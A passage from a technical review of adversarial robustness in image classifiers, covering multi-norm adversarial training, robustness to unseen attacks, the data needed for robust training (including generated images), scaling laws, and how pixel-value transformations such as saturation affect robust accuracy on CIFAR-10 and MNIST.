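the l2 length of the weights is less than m/√(ε₁ε∞). No l2 attack can succeed with a limit up to √(ε₁ε∞), which is √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61 for CIFAR-10 and so covers the usual 0.5. For an arbitrary classifier the guarantee reaches only about 0.22, so the method relies on networks being roughly linear near each image.

The method, E-AT, runs one attack per batch and more often picks the one that currently causes more errors. Croce and Hein used it to fine-tune existing networks, that is, to train them a little further. They compared it with the other strategies by fine-tuning a small l-infinity network for three epochs:

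| Fine-tuning method | Union accuracy | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None (l-infinity training only) | 7.7% | 151 seconds |
| "Average" | 40.6% | 479 seconds |
| "Max" | 42.2% | 466 seconds |
| Multi steepest descent | 42.6% | 306 seconds |
| E-AT | 42.2% | 160 seconds |

Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of the large network mentioned above from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its robust accuracy rose to 78.2% for l2 and 58.3% for l1, but fell by 11.3 points for l-infinity. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S from 2.7% to 26.7%. Such short fine-tuning works only if the network is already robust, since fine-tuning a standard network gave poor results. A small network trained from scratch with E-AT on CIFAR-10 reached 42.4% union accuracy, close to the 44.0% of "max".

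*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested E-AT with a larger l2 limit of 1.5, where the argument for linear classifiers no longer applies. E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for the "max" strategy, and it was weakest against l2 attacks. E-AT's shortcut therefore seems to fail about where the theory predicts.

Jiang and Singh also noticed that fine-tuning an l-infinity network on l1 examples quickly destroys its l-infinity robustness. RAMP limits this damage by adding a penalty to the "max" loss. The penalty applies to images that the network still classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack, and it grows as the outputs under the l1 attack move away from those under the l-infinity attack. At the usual limits, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, compared with 51.6% and 23.4% for E-AT on the same networks. The ImageNet gain came with a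 2.4-point drop in clean accuracy.

Later gains are also modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines specialised sub-networks and weights them differently for each image. It reports union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent, and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.84%. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy at two less common sets of limits.

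### Attacks that no norm limits

An attacker can also rotate or shift an image, which changes many pixel values by large amounts but leaves the content easy to recognize. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks had 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose between an l-infinity attack and rotating or shifting the image. Training on both kinds of attack with the "max" strategy raised the 8.7% to 65.7%.

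Even that network was weaker against a mixture of attacks, such as half the permitted rotation combined with half the l-infinity limit, which lowered its accuracy to 56.0%. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. In a linear classifier, such a mixture shifts the output by at most a weighted average of the shifts the two changes cause separately, so the shift is never more than the larger of the two. This bound doesn't hold for mixtures that include rotation, because rotation changes which pixel value each weight multiplies.

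Training on several norms gives some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Croce and Hein tested networks on eight attacks, including patches, image frames, artificial fog and elastic distortion. Their E-AT network, trained on several norms, averaged 40.4% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for l-infinity training. The gain came from attacks that alter small parts of the image and from one that exploits JPEG compression. The attacks on small parts of the image are not entirely new to a network trained on l1 attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels. Against fog, snow, elastic distortion and striped noise, E-AT did slightly worse than l-infinity training.

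### Six unseen attacks on hundreds of models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, made a much broader comparison, with 706 models in all. For threat shift, they left the test images as they were and attacked them in six ways that the usual training does not include. Two attacks have norm limits, one with a larger ε and one with the other norm. The other four work differently:

- StAdv moves pixels by small distances, which slightly warps the image.
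- ReColor remaps the image's colours, changing similar colours in similar ways.
- PPGD changes pixel values while keeping a perceptual distance small. The distance, LPIPS, compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. PPGD projects the image back whenever it exceeds the limit.
- LPA uses the same distance, but discourages large values with a penalty in the attack's loss.

The table shows how much lower, on average, mean robust accuracy is under the six unseen attacks than robust accuracy under the training attack. The last column is an extrapolation, explained below.

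| Models trained for | Larger ε | Other norm | Average fall | Extrapolated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 12/255 | l2, 0.5 | 18 points | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 1 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 42 points | 35% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 8/255 | l2, 1 | 22 points | 52% |

The much larger fall for l2 models is partly due to the choice of tests. CIFAR-10 l-infinity models often do better against an l2 attack at 0.5 than against the l-infinity attack used in their training, as in Croce and Hein's comparison. The l2 models are tested at double their training limit and against l-infinity attacks that can reach far outside the l2 ball used in training.

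Most of the drop in robust accuracy for l-infinity models comes from the four attacks without norm limits. A ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training had 49.4% robust accuracy under its own attack. It averaged 45.5% under the two norm-bounded attacks and 19.1% under the other four.

Li and colleagues also tested whether robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to other attacks. They fitted a straight line for each attack and computed R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains. For the norm-bounded attacks, R² was above 0.7 in every setting. It was close to 0 for StAdv and LPA on CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, and low for PPGD, but the correlation was strong for ReColor. Progress on the usual benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to warping or to perceptual attacks.

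The ceilings come from extending the lines to 100% robust accuracy under the training attack. They are rough guides at best, because they assume that the trend continues far beyond existing models. The CIFAR-10 l2 network of Wang and colleagues has already exceeded the l2 ceiling of 35%, averaging 36.65% under the six attacks with only 84.97% robust accuracy under its training attack. Li and colleagues note that their l2 models and the published ones follow different lines, so a single line fits neither group well.

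Training on an attack without a norm limit helps against that attack but can reduce robustness to norm-bounded attacks. A network trained on LPIPS-limited changes averaged 48.4% accuracy under the four attacks without norm limits, two of which also use LPIPS distance. Under the standard l-infinity attack, its accuracy was 28.6%, and a network trained on StAdv had 0.1%.

### Methods above the trend

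Four methods did clearly better on the unseen attacks than expected from their robustness to the training attack. *Hypersphere embedding* rescales the network's features and final-layer weights to a fixed length, so that only the angles between them affect the class scores. *Margin maximisation* sets a separate training limit for each image, based on its distance from the decision boundary. *Classifier mixing*, Bai's method, combines a standard network with a robust one. *Variation regularisation* penalises differences between the internal features of two altered versions of the same image.

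| Method (CIFAR-10, l-infinity) | Training attack | Mean of six unseen attacks | Above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.84% | 46.20% | 16.2 points |
| Margin maximisation | 41.86% | 35.12% | 10.7 points |
| Classifier mixing | 69.50% | 46.71% | 9.4 points |
| Variation regularisation | 49.92% | 34.70% | 6.6 points |

Variation regularisation gave much lower clean accuracy than the PGD network in the same comparison (72.72% against 86.52%). Larger models tended to fall further below the trend, because most of their additional robustness was to the training attack.

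These gains may partly reflect weak attacks. Li and colleagues used a faster substitute for AutoAttack in their norm-bounded tests. It slightly overestimated the robustness of the margin-maximisation network, so they used a stronger attack on that network. Their comparison with AutoAttack did not cover StAdv, ReColor, PPGD or LPA. These four attacks all use gradients, so gradient masking could make a model look robust to them.

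Hypersphere embedding's advantage is especially suspect. It beat a comparable PGD network by only 0.3 points under the training attack but by 18.3 points under the unseen ones, and it changes the scale of the class scores, which can mask gradients. Classifier mixing is also suspect because it is weak against black-box attacks, as described earlier. Testing each defence with versions of the four attacks adapted to it, or with gradient-free attacks, would show how much of the advantage is real.

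## How much training data is needed, and of what quality

Adversarially trained networks are usually far more robust on their training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a CIFAR-10 network with 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points less than on its training images. The gap was small on MNIST. They proved that a dataset can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one.

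### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The main model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and d features. Each class has a pattern, θ for class +1 and −θ for class −1, and every example is its class's pattern plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. A simple estimate of θ is the average of the training examples after each is multiplied by its label, and a linear classifier can use this estimate as its weights.

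Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. With one training example, each weight is typically off by 5, so it has the right sign only 58% of the time. But the score of a new example is a sum of 10,000 products, and most of the errors cancel. The score is on average 10,000 towards the right class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

As before, an l-infinity attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the errors don't cancel in that sum. Averaging over more examples shrinks the errors and therefore the damage. At ε = 0.5:

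| Training examples | Average score without attack | Lost to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | about 29% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 99.5% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | over 99.9% |

The number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²σ². The dimension d matters because it determines how much noise the clean task can tolerate. With more features to add up, the noise σ can grow in proportion to d^(1/4) before one example stops being enough for clean accuracy. At that noise level, Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging about ε²√d examples gives 99% robust accuracy, and that no algorithm can do meaningfully better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. Sixteen times as many features therefore require about four times as many examples. The requirement would hardly change if the noise stayed fixed as d grew. Schmidt and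 colleagues accept that real images may be less noisy than their model.

The lower limit holds for every algorithm because a few noisy examples give only a weak estimate of θ. If every entry of the best possible estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. Judging by the training data, both classes are then noise centred on zero. The proof draws θ at random, so the learner knows nothing about it in advance. An algorithm with built-in knowledge of what images look like could need less data.

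In the paper's second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need about √d examples (up to a logarithm) to be robust. But if a classifier first rounds every feature to +1 or −1, which erases any change smaller than 1, one example is enough for robustness too. Robustness can therefore require very different amounts of data on two datasets that are equally easy to classify.

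MNIST resembles the second model, since its pixels are nearly all black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for a given robust accuracy, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

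### When more data hurts

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) showed that adding data to adversarial training can also increase the error on unaltered inputs. In its clearest example, there is a row of positions along a horizontal line, each with a point of class +1 at a height μ above the line and a point of class −1 the same distance below it. The classifier sets the height of the boundary separately at each position and leaves the boundary on the line at positions with no training data.

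If ε is larger than 2μ, an attacker can push a point past its counterpart in the other class. To protect a training point of class +1, the boundary has to drop so far that the −1 point at the same position is on the wrong side. Positions without training data have no such errors, so the expected clean error rises with every added example. If ε is below 2μ, the clean error is zero for any number of examples.

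Min and colleagues also found that more data helped under weak attacks and hurt under strong ones in support vector machines and linear regression. In the support vector machine, more data already hurt at ε = 0.7, although the class averages were at +1 and −1 in each feature. They also proved, for a linear loss, that at intermediate ε the clean loss can fall, rise and fall again as data are added. That proof is doubtful because it uses a formula that gives a feature a weight of the wrong sign whenever the feature's measured average is smaller than ε. Setting that weight to zero would lower the worst-case loss and remove the intermediate rise, though more data would still hurt under strong attacks.

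The example with the row of positions requires an attack that can cross the whole gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between photographs of different classes and found them much larger than the usual attack limits. On CIFAR-10, adding suitable images has so far raised both clean and robust accuracy.

### Unlabelled photographs

In the Gaussian model, a classifier learned from one labelled example is accurate enough to label further examples. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that training on these self-labelled examples gives high robust accuracy. Robustness in this model therefore requires many more inputs but hardly any more labels. This makes sense because robustness mostly means that the answer stays the same around each input, which can be checked without a label.

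Their method for networks, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then runs adversarial training on both sets with the TRADES loss. For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from, and left out any that were close to a test image. Robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Standard training with the same extra photographs gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness.

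SVHN's 531,000 additional images come with correct labels, so they can be used to test how much the labels matter. At a limit of 4/255, adding the images with self-assigned labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using the correct labels instead raised it only to 86.4%.

Each extra image helps less as more are added. On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 gave about half the gain of the full 500,000. Relevance also matters, although the method still helped noticeably when half of the extra images were picked at random from the collection.

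### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, showed that adversarial training could do without it. They trained generative models on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone and added the generated images to the training set. Most of their results used DDPM, an early diffusion model. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* replaced it with a newer one, EDM, and kept almost the same training procedure. All the networks in this table are WideResNet-70-16:

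| Generated images | Clean accuracy, l-infinity training | Robust accuracy, l-infinity, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 74.50% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 86.94% | 63.58% | 78.31% |
| 100 million, DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% | not reported |
| 1 million, EDM | 91.98% | 65.54% | 81.16% |
| 50 million, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% | 84.86% |

One million images from EDM, the newer model, helped almost as much as 100 million from DDPM, the older one. Differences other than image quality may explain part of this. EDM generated each image for a chosen class, whereas a classifier had to label the DDPM images afterwards, and the million EDM images were the highest-scoring of five million.

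Images derived from the original 50,000 can help because the generator's architecture and training method add assumptions about how images vary, even though the generator cannot add information about the pictured objects that its training images lack. Assumptions of this kind are prior knowledge that could get around Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit on the amount of training data needed.

Generated images can raise robust accuracy more when the generator was trained on more photographs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from an EDM trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With images from an EDM trained on the full ImageNet, it reached 31.30%. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points from generated images.

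### Which images help

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They feed real and generated images through Inception, a standard image-recognition network, and compare the mean and covariance of its internal responses between the two sets. The FID is 0 if the means and covariances match exactly, and larger values mean a greater difference.

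Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 with a million images from each of several generators, each mixed with real images in the best proportion:

| Source of the additional images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
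| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The images in the second row are coloured blurs, but even they raised robustness by almost a point. Of the last two generators, StyleGAN2 has the better FID, but its images gave 2.6 points less robustness than those from DDPM. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training images, so its output added less that was new.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, looked for a measure with a firmer basis. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the mean distance from an example to the nearest input that h gets wrong. They then proved that, for a stand-in distribution D̃ with the same mix of classes,

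| Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D) | ≤ W(D, D̃)

Here W is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing real and generated images within each class. If a generated image is 0.2 from its real partner and 0.7 from the nearest error, then the real image is between 0.5 and 0.9 from its own nearest error. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

The bound holds for any classifier, but it applies to mean distances, not to robust accuracy at a fixed ε. A mean of 0.5 could describe a classifier whose errors are all exactly 0.5 away, or one that has no robustness on half of the images and a distance of 1 on the rest. The bound is also uninformative when W is larger than the robustness.

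W is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues proposed a substitute. They train a second network to tell real from generated images while an attacker alters both, and record how quickly its accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes. A fast fall suggests that the two distributions are close. Without the attacker, even a four-layer network could identify the generated images almost perfectly for every generator they tried, so its accuracy could not be used to rank them. The substitute ranked the generators correctly where FID did not. In theory, it gives only a lower bound on W, so a good score does not guarantee that W is small.

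### Augmentation and wrong labels

Cropping, blending or recolouring existing images is an easier way to enlarge a dataset, and it works well in standard training. It has helped much less in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues got essentially no improvement from Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, or AutoAugment, which combines many kinds of alteration.

Gowal and colleagues' explanation is that augmented images stay close to the training images, while good generated images fill in the space between them. They searched for the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 blended images among the training images, the test images and the other blended images, using distances between Inception's responses. For 90% of the blended images, the nearest neighbour was a training image. Of the DDPM images, 29% were nearest to a training image and another 29% to a test image.

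Generated images can also prevent robust overfitting, the late loss of robustness described earlier, but only if they are good enough. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues tested images from three generators as extra training data, without using weight averaging. Only the DDPM images kept robust accuracy stable after the learning rate dropped.

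Wrong labels do less harm than one might expect. Gowal and colleagues normally labelled their generated images with a classifier that was 95.68% accurate on CIFAR-10. With one that was only 74.47% accurate, the WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the better labels and 54.44% without generated images. The larger WideResNet-70-16 lost 3.75 points, more than half of its gain from the generated images, so label quality may matter more for large networks.

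### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They made 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. They based their predictions on runs that used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights and 5 to 100 million generated images. In these runs, the network saw nearly every image only once. To vary the quality, they changed the generator or the number of steps it took per image, which gave FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

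They fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality. Quality enters through

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

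with A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Poorer images raise the loss that can never be removed and reduce the part that more images can remove.

For the largest of the eight networks with 100 million images at an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. Most of the loss is thus out of reach of a larger network or more images of that quality. A second fitted formula converts loss to accuracy:

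robust accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 · L

By these formulas, ten times as many images would add only about three points of robust accuracy.

The law implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases, and that the previous record-holding network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network with 267 million. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. With a larger computing budget and 300 million different synthetic images, some used twice in training, Bartoldson and colleagues reached their record of about 74%.

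### What the plateau assumes

With unlimited perfect images (FID = 0) and an infinitely large network, only the constant 0.48 remains, which converts to about 90% robust accuracy. If the images instead had an FID of 1.65, the best in the experiments, the maximum would be about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. That is almost a billion times as many as their best network needed, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

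These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The loss has to follow the same curve far beyond the data, at an image quality that no generator in the study reached.
- The conversion from loss to accuracy has to stay linear. It cannot do so all the way, since it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero.
- The architecture and training method have to stay the same. A better method would have its own constants.

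The estimate of the computation needed to reach 90% robustness is especially uncertain because 90% is almost exactly the ceiling implied by the first formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, which gave similar results on most points but put the remaining loss at 0.52, implying a ceiling of about 87%. If so, no amount of computation would reach 90%. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that, with current methods, each further point of robustness on CIFAR-10 takes much more computation than the last.

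### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified, either under AutoAttack or even without it. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three researchers also classified the originals.

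The team members got about 64% of the attacked images they were shown right on average. Assuming they would also have recognised every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, which is the source of the claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. But they scored only about 25 points higher on the originals of the same images, so roughly a third of their errors would probably have occurred without any attack.

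A stricter count gives a lower figure. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

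The finding comes from only three people, all from the team that built the network, and the images are tiny. Still, it undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label. The attacks were aimed at an unusually robust network, which responds to shapes and textures that people also use, so the changes that fool it often add part of another animal to the image. Attacks should therefore alter the true label more often as networks become more robust. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence, because the more flexible formula gives a plateau three points lower.

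### More data without adversarial training

Larger datasets improve robustness much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models came from supervised, self-supervised and image-text training, and the paper lists none of them as adversarially trained. The attacks had no norm limit, did not use gradients, and included colour shifts, geometric masks laid over the image, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style.

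Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web.

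This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results on the importance of quality, but it provides little evidence about l2 or l-infinity robustness. A standard network can do well against masks and colour shifts and still have no robustness to PGD. The self-trained network of Carmon and colleagues had none, even with 500,000 additional photographs.

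## How changing the pixel values of a dataset changes the robustness reached

The robustness that training reaches also depends on how a dataset represents its images. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed only the pixel values of a dataset's images, for example by raising the contrast, and kept what the images showed and their labels the same. They tested a wide range of such changes on CIFAR-10. Standard training reached almost the same accuracy on every version, but the robust accuracy from PGD training ranged from 33% to 79%.

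Ding and colleagues started from the observation that PGD training reaches far higher robust accuracy on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though the usual ε for MNIST is almost ten times as large. The best clean accuracies on the two datasets are less than 3 points apart. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, while CIFAR-10 values spread over the whole range. The researchers therefore made MNIST less black-and-white and CIFAR-10 more so.

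Each network was trained and tested on the same version of the dataset. The experiments therefore measure how much robustness the same training method achieves when all the training and test images have been changed in the same way, not how well a network handles images unlike those it was trained on.

### Smoothing and saturation

Ding and colleagues smoothed MNIST by replacing each pixel's value with the average over a square window around it, if that average was larger. The strokes stay white but gain a grey border. With a window three pixels wide, a row that crosses a vertical stroke changes from 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0.33, 1, 1, 0.33, 0.

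For CIFAR-10, they used saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with

x̂ = ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) + ½

At p = 2 the image stays the same. Higher levels of p push every pixel value towards 0 or 1, and an infinite p turns each value into exactly 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull the values towards mid-grey.

All the attacks were l-infinity PGD, with 40 steps at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ten steps at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST results:

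| MNIST version | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised (rounded to 0 or 1) | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, window of 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, window of 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothed, window of 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

The differences were larger on CIFAR-10:

| Saturation level | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
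|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between levels 1 and 16, robust accuracy rises by 46 points, while the accuracy of standard training varies by about 2 points. From level 64 on, standard training also loses accuracy, probably because the images have lost information.

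Ding and colleagues also measured how often the attack failed to change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. This share rose from 43.6% on the original images to 68.7% at level 4, 93.8% at level 8 and 98.4% at level 16. At the highest levels, nearly all the remaining errors also occur without an attack.

These figures come from PGD alone, so stronger attacks would probably lower some of them. But a short argument shows that such high robust accuracy is possible for the most saturated images.

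### Why black and white pixels are easy to protect

If every pixel value is exactly 0 or 1 and an l-infinity attacker can change each one by less than 0.5, rounding the attacked image recovers the original. A classifier that rounds its input first therefore has equal robust and clean accuracy, as in the second data model of Schmidt and colleagues. On binarised MNIST, a standard network with a rounding step in front would keep its 98.5% clean accuracy under any l-infinity attack at ε = 0.3. PGD training reached 98.1% robust accuracy without a built-in rounding step.

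Ding and colleagues confirmed with a certified method that binarised digits are easier to protect. They trained a network at ε = 0.3 and proved that at most 3.00% of the binarised test images were misclassified or could be successfully attacked. On ordinary MNIST, the same method gave a bound of 37.70%.

Ordinary MNIST is close enough to binary that rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 works fairly well as a defense. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 can push at most about 47 of the 784 pixels across the midpoint. A standard network with rounded inputs had at most 11.4% error under an iterative white-box attack, about as good as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*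 (2019), adding a rounding step to adversarial training on MNIST raised robust accuracy from 89.72% to 91.14%.

This protection is narrow. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the l-infinity attack cut the accuracy of both the rounding network and the network of Mądry and colleagues to 65%. Without the attack, both networks misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits. Flipping five random pixels in addition to the rotation lowered both networks' accuracy under attack to below 50%.

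Against l2 attacks, the guarantee depends on how many pixels the attacker can move to the midpoint between their two values. Moving one binary pixel that far adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared length of the perturbation, so an attacker with limit ε can do this to at most 4ε² pixels. That is one pixel at ε = 0.5, 9 at 1.5 and 81 at 4.5. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained only on l-infinity attacks, had quite good accuracy under l2 PGD at ε = 4.5. Gradient masking of the kind that Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST probably inflated that result.

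Rounding can also make a classifier too stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers an MNIST model that thresholds its inputs to resist l-infinity changes of up to about 0.5. Some changes within that limit turn the digit into one that people label differently, but the model still assigns the original label with high confidence, and a robustness test would count this as a success.

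### What rounding could achieve on saturated CIFAR-10

The same argument covers much of the saturation experiment. CIFAR-10 images have 256 brightness levels, so no pixel value is exactly 0.5. The two closest are 127/255 and 128/255, and saturation moves them apart:

| Saturation level | The two middle values become | Rounding undoes changes smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 0.498 and 0.502 | 0.002 |
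| 4 | 0.469 and 0.531 | 0.0313 |
| 8 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.250 and 0.750 | 0.250 |

The attack limit is 8/255, or 0.0314. From level 8 on, rounding therefore turns any attacked image into the same black-and-white image as the clean one. Standard training reached 80.3% accuracy on fully binarised images, so a classifier with 80.3% robust accuracy exists for each of these levels. PGD training came within about 2 points of that accuracy.

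Adversarially trained networks also have a clean accuracy close to 80% at all these levels, even where standard training reaches 93%. They evidently use little besides which side of 0.5 each value is on. Finer differences in value add about 13 points of clean accuracy under standard training, but an attacker can alter them too easily for adversarially trained networks to rely on them.

At level 4, rounding fails only for the two middle brightness levels, and only narrowly. If ε were 0.2% smaller, a simple classifier that rounds its input would undo every change and guarantee 80.3% robust accuracy. PGD training reached 64.0%, about 16 points less, and such a small reduction in ε would hardly have helped it. The network had 99.7% robust accuracy on the training images, so its robustness did not generalize well to new ones. Low robust accuracy can therefore reflect the limits of the training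 method as much as those of the data.

### The same ε on a different ruler

Changing the pixel values also changes how large ε is relative to the differences between images. If every value moves halfway towards mid-grey, for example, the differences between images halve, so a fixed ε becomes twice as large relative to them. A network could double the contrast again in its first layer, but that would also double the attacker's change. Apart from the limits on pixel values at 0 and 1, attacking the half-contrast images at ε is therefore the same problem as attacking the originals at 2ε. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives a formal version of this scaling argument for linear regression.

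Saturation increases some differences between pixel values and reduces others. At level 4, two mid-grey values of 0.45 and 0.55 become about 0.34 and 0.66, so a change of 8/255 covers only 10% of the gap between them instead of 31%. At level 1, the same two values become 0.495 and 0.505, so the attacker can easily reverse their order. Level 4 shrinks the gap between light shades. Values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.89 and 0.95, so a change of 8/255 covers about half of the gap instead of a third.

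This unevenness helps explain why robust accuracy rises with saturation while the clean accuracy of the same networks falls. A uniform change in contrast would not have both effects. In Hou and Liu's experiments, which used a different network, halving ε from 8/255 to 4/255 in both training and testing raised robust accuracy by about 22 points, similar to the gain from saturation at level 4. But it also raised clean accuracy by more than 4 points, whereas saturation at level 4 lowered it by 5.

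The ruler reading explains the smoothing results less well. Smoothing changes the number of grey pixels around the strokes, but the digit still runs from full black to full white, so the contrast between stroke and background stays the same. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can lighten a border pixel from 0.45 to 0.75 and darken a stroke pixel from 1 to 0.7, and then no threshold can separate the border from the stroke. The ruler reading also can't account for the 16 points that PGD training missed at level 4, because that classifier faces the same ε on the same images.

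### Brightness and outlines

Ding and colleagues also tried two changes that resemble ordinary image processing. Gamma correction replaces each pixel value x with x^γ, which brightens the image if γ is below 1 and darkens it if γ is above 1. On CIFAR-10, for γ between 0.6 and 1.4, clean accuracy hardly changed with standard training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with PGD training.

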